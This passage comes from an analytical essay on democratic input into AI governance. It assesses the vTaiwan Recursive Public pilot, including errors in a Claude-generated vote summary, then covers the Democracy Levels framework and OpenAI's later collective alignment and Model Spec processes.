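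However, the cohort and format changed along with the question. The team put the broad question to an international group, many of whom were British or worked in AI. It put the second question to a global youth network over two days and to a Taiwanese group with its own opening statements. Any of these differences could have affected the result. To isolate the effect of the question, the team would have had to give both questions to the same people or randomly split one cohort between them.

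The difference between Taiwan and the youth cohort is even harder to explain by the narrowness of the question, because both groups had the same one. Their shares of firm consensus differ by 53 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the international cohort and Taiwan. The face-to-face meeting can't explain much of this, since most of the Taiwanese participants had joined before it. The opening statements may explain more. According to the moderators, the five statements with the most support in Taiwan were fairly neutral, including calls for AI to be open and understandable and to respect privacy. Several of the youth statements set human rights directly against national law or custom.

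The second question also probably wasn't narrow. Jia-Wei Cui, who co-wrote the report, told the Taiwanese meeting that the question was very abstract, covered a lot and came with few concrete cases. It differs from the agenda question mainly because it asks people to choose between values. The pilot therefore gives some reason to expect disagreement when a question forces such a choice, but it provides little evidence about narrow questions that don't.

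### The summary made with Claude

Claude sorted the statements from the youth discussion into three themes and gave vote totals for each:

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

The totals in this table can't be sums of all the votes. The disagree votes add up to 203, but the statement on women's rights alone has 207, and the four statements that the report lists with the table have 544 in total.

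The figures don't fit two other interpretations either. If a vote against local adaptation counted as a vote for universal principles, the first two statements on the youth list would give the universal theme 402 agree votes, but it has only 281. If the figures were numbers of people who disagreed with at least one statement in a theme, the theme containing the women's rights statement would have at least 207 people, but no theme has more than 104. Claude may have added up only some of the statements or produced figures with no basis in the data.

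The report is also inconsistent about the number of youth statements. It gives 51 in the summary of results and 59 in the section on Claude, which says that 54 received at least ten votes. The three themes contain 54 statements, so Claude probably worked from those 54. The inconsistency hardly affects the main result, since two statements are about 4% of 51 and 3% of 59. But along with the vote totals, it suggests that nobody checked the numbers carefully before publication.

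The "strong alignment" the team reported between Claude's summary and the analysts' can therefore only refer to the general picture. Even there the match is loose, because the analysts saw an even split, while Claude's summary put universal principles ahead. Claude also proposed three policies, including different national rules within a global framework, but the report gives no votes on them, so readers can't tell whether participants would have supported them.

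Errors like these matter more in a recursive process than in an ordinary report, because each group starts from the previous group's summary. If the next group had read that only 104 votes opposed local adaptation, it would have started with a false idea of what the young people thought. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the team could have avoided this one in 2023 by calculating the totals from the Polis data with a few lines of code and using Claude only for the wording.

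### The case for "voices in the room"

Devine and colleagues use the phrase "voices in the room" for vTaiwan's stakeholder approach, in which a sample doesn't have to mirror the population. The people a decision affects most may be a small minority, and a representative sample of a thousand might include only a few of them. The team also had a more practical reason for preferring communities that already had experience of deliberation. According to the proposal, newcomers often lack the skills to take part effectively in a short project.

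This defence works best for the meeting in Taiwan, where people from Indigenous, migrant and LGBTQ groups could speak about how AI might affect them. It is weaker for the international cohort. The team announced the project widely and accepted whoever came, which gave the most places to British people and people in AI. Their interests matter, but there is no obvious reason for them to make up half of a discussion about what humanity should do. The Collective Intelligence Project's risk study, by contrast, had a representative sample, but only of Americans.

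A stakeholder approach to a question about religious countries and LGBTQ rights also needs religious people and LGBTQ people from the countries concerned, but the report doesn't give the number of either in the youth cohort. The 144 votes for reflecting religious traditions could have come mostly from people who live in such countries or mostly from people who don't, and the result would mean something different in each case.

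### What the team planned and what it delivered

Besides the two snapshots, vTaiwan and Chatham House had planned to measure how consensus changed over time. They also promised a declaration of values "made by participants" and hoped to present the findings to leaders at the British government's AI summit in autumn 2023. vTaiwan and Chatham House told people who signed up that they were committed to giving the community a voice at the summit.

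The team ran an exercise that was in some ways larger and more varied than it had proposed, with three cohorts and two questions. But the final report doesn't include a declaration by the participants, compare their views at different times, or mention the summit. Analysts did send their summary of the youth discussion back to the community. The report doesn't describe what participants thought of it or whether anyone changed their mind.

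The clearest link between two stages was in Taiwan, where online votes set the topics for the meeting and more people voted online afterwards. But vTaiwan had worked this way for years, and both stages involved the same community and question. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more time to "truly test" how the results of one process can feed into another.

OpenAI also took a smaller part than the team had wanted. Cui told the Taiwanese meeting that the organisers had invited the company but could not get anyone to come, although OpenAI had joined a roundtable in Britain. He himself raised the risk of "open washing", in which a company funds public participation mainly to look open. The organisers hoped to reduce that risk by publishing their records and involving OpenAI as much as they could. vTaiwan's usual process includes a responder who answers participants, and Cui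 said the community was still considering whether an AI company should take that role. One participant said that knowing the advice would go to a private company changed how she thought about the questions, because she didn't accept such a company as a judge of bias.

The Taiwanese members returned to some of these problems the following year, in planning notes for Lin's talk about the project. The notes, vTaiwan's *20240222 TiCTeC call for proposal* (2024), mention the mix of participants, the difficulty of running a meeting online and in person at once, and cultural differences between the British and Taiwanese teams. They also include the line "It's down to OpenAI in the end", which refers to decisions about how its AI should work. Lin gave the talk on 13 June 2024, according to mySociety (2024).

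By then vTaiwan was also looking at domestic policy. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, a presentation from December 2023 (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), listed guidelines on generative AI and a basic law on AI among the topics for 2024. In November 2024 the community began a series of meetings that kept the most successful part of the pilot's design. According to vTaiwan, organisers collect opinions online beforehand so that people can spend the meeting on the points where they disagree most. The members chose the first topic, which was whether Taiwan's central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking.

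## The Democracy Levels framework and the power given to public input

The team behind the pilot concluded that governing AI is partly "a question of politics and power". Devine and colleagues suggested a follow-up in which a few communities, including young people, experts and company staff, would work together on one concrete decision at an AI company and have "limited but novel decision-making power". They didn't say how much power the communities would have or how a company would hand it over. The Democracy Levels framework sets out the options.

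*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the framework. Devine is the sixth of fourteen authors, and the paper's views are those of the group. Several authors worked for organisations that run or supply deliberative processes, and two worked at Meta, whose exercises the paper rates.

The Democracy Levels framework defines a process as democratic if its participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. Elections and citizens' assemblies meet this definition. Making AI free or open for anyone to use does not, although people in the industry often call that "democratising" AI.

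### The six levels

The scale starts from a unilateral authority, a body such as an AI company that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval. It then measures how many parts of the decision a democratic process has taken over. The idea comes partly from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the software. The running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

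| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Participants make recommendations. The company interprets them and writes the rules. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Participants write the rules. The company applies them as written unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria that it set beforehand. |
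| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the participants' rules unless a procedure agreed beforehand finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | The company commits in advance to a binding process, for example whenever it is about to deploy a model. |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when and how to update the rules, and they check each other's power. |

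L2 requires more than L1 from both participants and the company. Advice can take any form, but at L2 participants have to produce text that the company can use directly. The most popular statements in the Recursive Public, such as the calls for education and transparency, would have needed another round of drafting to meet that requirement. How much power L2 transfers depends on the veto. If the veto criteria are broad enough, the company can still reject almost anything, though it has to reject a specific text and can't quietly reinterpret it.

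At L3 the company gives up the veto, but it still chooses whether to ask the public, so it can limit public input to decisions it doesn't mind losing. L4 removes that choice within an agreed area. L5 goes further because whoever sets the conditions for L4 could otherwise choose ones that are rarely met.

A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that puts the release of new models at L2 and the rules for training them at L4. They don't think every decision should move up the scale. In their questions for decision-makers, they treat emergencies and clear existing law as reasons for a lower level. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision has good or bad effects on outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense.

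### Why the quality of the process matters

The levels measure only how much power has moved. To judge whether a process deserves that power, the authors add thirteen dimensions in three groups:

- **Process quality** covers whether the people deciding represent the population, know the important facts, deliberate properly and reach a usable decision. It also covers whether the process can withstand manipulation and whether outsiders can understand and check it.
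- **Delegation** concerns the company or regulator. It has to fit the process into its operations, commit to the results, and be technically and legally able to bind itself.
- **Trust** concerns everyone else. The public has to know about the process, be willing to take part and accept it as legitimate, and outside watchdogs have to check that the authority keeps its promises.

Giving a poor process more power can do harm, because it can bind a company to a bad decision. If OpenAI had promised to adopt whatever the pilot's youth cohort decided, the majority's vote to reflect religious traditions would have shaped ChatGPT's answers in very religious countries, even if few of the voters lived in one. Ovadya and colleagues also expect a backlash when a process has more power than its quality justifies, which could make people less willing to trust a better one later.

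A good process can also have little power. The Democracy Levels paper includes a sample assessment of an imaginary British citizens' assembly, in which 100 people chosen by lottery spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. The government promises only to respond publicly to their recommendations, which would seem to put this careful and expensive exercise at L1. The sample also lists several weaknesses in the process, including that the organisers frame the question and that 100 seats leave out many small groups.

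These assessments consist of written answers to guiding questions, with no pass mark for each level. That suits a field with so little experience, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether a process was ready for L3. An assessor with a stake in the process could also be too generous. One of the fourteen authors, Michiel Bakker, helped develop the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements, and the paper includes a sample assessment of it. That assessment is fairly critical, though, on the grounds that participants can't talk to each other directly and could skew the result by misrepresenting their opinions.

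### Where the Recursive Public fits

Ovadya and colleagues rate some better-known exercises, including Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model. They describe it as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic edited the principles and trained a research model on them, and it later used one clause in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject what people proposed.

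Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's content decisions. Its rulings on individual posts are binding and regular, which puts them at L4, but its opinions on broader policy are only advisory, which puts them at L1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are supposed to be representative, but they are also at L1.

The paper's main text does not rate the Recursive Public, but L1 seems the best fit. The results went to OpenAI, which had no duty to act on them and had supplied the question for the second round. The opening question gave participants more say over the agenda than L1 requires, but L1 also assumes that the results inform a decision, and the pilot had no particular decision to inform.

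The framework also differs from the pilot report on representation. It assumes that a representative group, usually chosen by lottery, will make the decision at the essential stage, and one of its questions is whether the decision-makers have heard from those most affected. Under this approach, the Indigenous, migrant and LGBTQ participants at the Taiwanese meeting would inform a representative assembly's decision. That seems a better use of the pilot's strongest part, and it is close to how the Global Assembly used its witnesses.

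### What OpenAI did after the grants

In January 2024, two months after the pilot report, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. OpenAI's review of the ten grants mentions the Recursive Public pilot twice. It lists the pilot among three projects designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. It also reports that two teams, including the pilot's, found interest in using AI in democratic processes but caution about how much power to give AI systems and their developers. Neither passage mentions what the pilot's participants wanted from AI.

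Three months later Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, said the team was incorporating several of the grant prototypes into how OpenAI develops and releases models. Lee described five of the funded projects, but not the Recursive Public, in the talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024).

Much of OpenAI's later work on public input has concerned the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as a complement to the company's collective alignment work. By the February 2025 version, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input in the future.

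OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the most substantial exercise so far. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects the participants' views, because the model was trained on human preference data and may have favoured popular answers regardless of the Model Spec's content.

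Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. This process also looks like L1, since participants didn't write the proposals and the company could refuse any of them. But OpenAI agreed to change its rules in response, and there is no record of the Recursive Public having such an effect.

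The internal reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see from single answers, such as whether a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation. This is a fair reason not to adopt people's rankings automatically, but it also supports using deliberation, because assembly members could hear evidence about manipulation before recommending a rule. In this study people ranked answers on their own, and OpenAI acknowledged that participants had not weighed conflicts between principles and that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

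OpenAI didn't check with participants whether its proposed changes matched what they meant. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) brought back 685 of them for a later study, *CoVal*, but to rank new answers as a test of a scoring method. The method used about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many of them written by participants in the first study. OpenAI released the criteria as a research dataset and said they represented the participants' views, not its own. The dataset may help outsiders see where a model departs from what people want, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

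OpenAI makes the final decisions about its Model Spec internally. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The company says it has made many changes because of public feedback, including feedback from deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Its stated principles go further than this arrangement. In 2026 OpenAI researchers wrote that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", and in June OpenAI (2026) listed "Democratization" first among its five principles. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five core values on 29 October. Unless the approval process had changed since March, its own staff made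 the final decision on those values too.

There is no documented case of OpenAI changing a model or a policy because of the Recursive Public. The company doesn't mention the pilot in its 2025 study or in its March 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec. The pilot may have had some indirect influence, because the Collective Alignment team grew out of the grant programme and Tyna Eloundou, who helped run the programme, was a core contributor to the 2025 study. But the pilot was one of ten projects in the programme, and the 2025 study used a single round of individual rankings rather than a recursive process.

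### Whether companies would share power

The scale may offer some protection against the open washing that Cui feared. Ovadya and colleagues hope it will help outsiders show when an organisation claims to be more democratic than it is. It should work against a company that describes advice as control. It is less useful for comparing advisory exercises, because L1 covers both a consultation that changes a model and one that the company ignores. The questions about delegation, such as whether the company has publicly committed to act on the results, could separate the two, but somebody outside the company would still have to demand answers.

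It is harder to explain why a company would go beyond L1. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power is a much smaller burden than complying with new regulation, facing a forced break-up or losing the public's trust, but they give no figures. They add that a democratic decision can settle disputes that would otherwise leave a company unable to act. Lee gave similar reasons for OpenAI to involve the public, including greater trust, less severe legislation and products that suit local markets. A company could get many of these benefits from advice that it remains free to reject. Binding itself makes more sense where critics will attack whatever it decides, as with content moderation. Meta accepted binding rulings on moderation, but only for individual posts, which suggests that voluntary commitments are possible but that companies may keep them narrow.

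Some critics would therefore leave the matter to governments. The authors agree that regulation is crucial but think it is not enough, because companies know more about their systems, can act faster and operate across borders. Some governments are also undemocratic. The authors suggest developing these processes in industry and moving them into government later. That might be quicker than waiting for every legislature to act, but only if companies volunteer, and they have little incentive to give the public more than an advisory role.

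The authors also reply to people who doubt that the public should have this power at all:

- To those who want individuals to choose for themselves, they concede that users should make most decisions. They want democratic processes for choices that affect other people, or where people's considered views differ from their everyday behaviour.
- To those who would leave AI to experts, they answer that experts should settle technical matters but that many decisions, such as which goals to give a system, depend on values.
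- To those who fear delay, they admit that democratic processes can be very slow. They expect investment in better methods to help, which is more a hope than a finding.

Others object that democracy also includes human rights and the rule of law, which a binding vote could override. This would have been a danger if the pilot's question about human rights and local culture had led to a binding decision. The Democracy Levels paper accepts the point and says that the levels measure a necessary part of democracy, not always a sufficient one. A company could protect rights by ruling out certain outcomes in advance, but then it would be deciding which rights count.

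### Whether institutions could run such processes

Sharing power would require capable public institutions as well as willingness. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that the software for large deliberations already exists but public institutions are unprepared to use it. Parliaments, local governments and electoral commissions have few technical staff. They buy tools under loose specifications, and they often waive their right to audit the algorithms or use it poorly. International norms exist for monitoring election technology, but there is no established standard for AI tools used in deliberation. These gaps would make it hard for governments to take over processes that companies had developed.

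Ovadya and colleagues respond to the problem of trust by favouring an outside specialist to run the process, partly to prevent fraud and partly so that improvements can spread between clients. But Weinberg warns that institutions unable to check a supplier's work become dependent on it. An outside specialist may protect participants from a company that wants a particular answer, but not from mistakes that neither the client nor the public can find.

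Weinberg illustrates such a mistake with an invented health-policy consultation in which an AI summary hides the particular concerns of Spanish speakers and presents a real split as agreement. Claude's impossible vote totals in The Recursive Public, which the team published, are an actual example. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the software classified their contributions and letting them report errors. That would be easier to arrange than a new international standard, and an AI company could require it of any supplier now.

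Ovadya and colleagues accept that organisations need practice and that attempting too much at once can backfire. Their framework lets a company start small by making a decision binding for only two years, or until a model passes a certain test. A trial like this on one narrow question would be close to the follow-up that Devine and his co-authors proposed in 2023.
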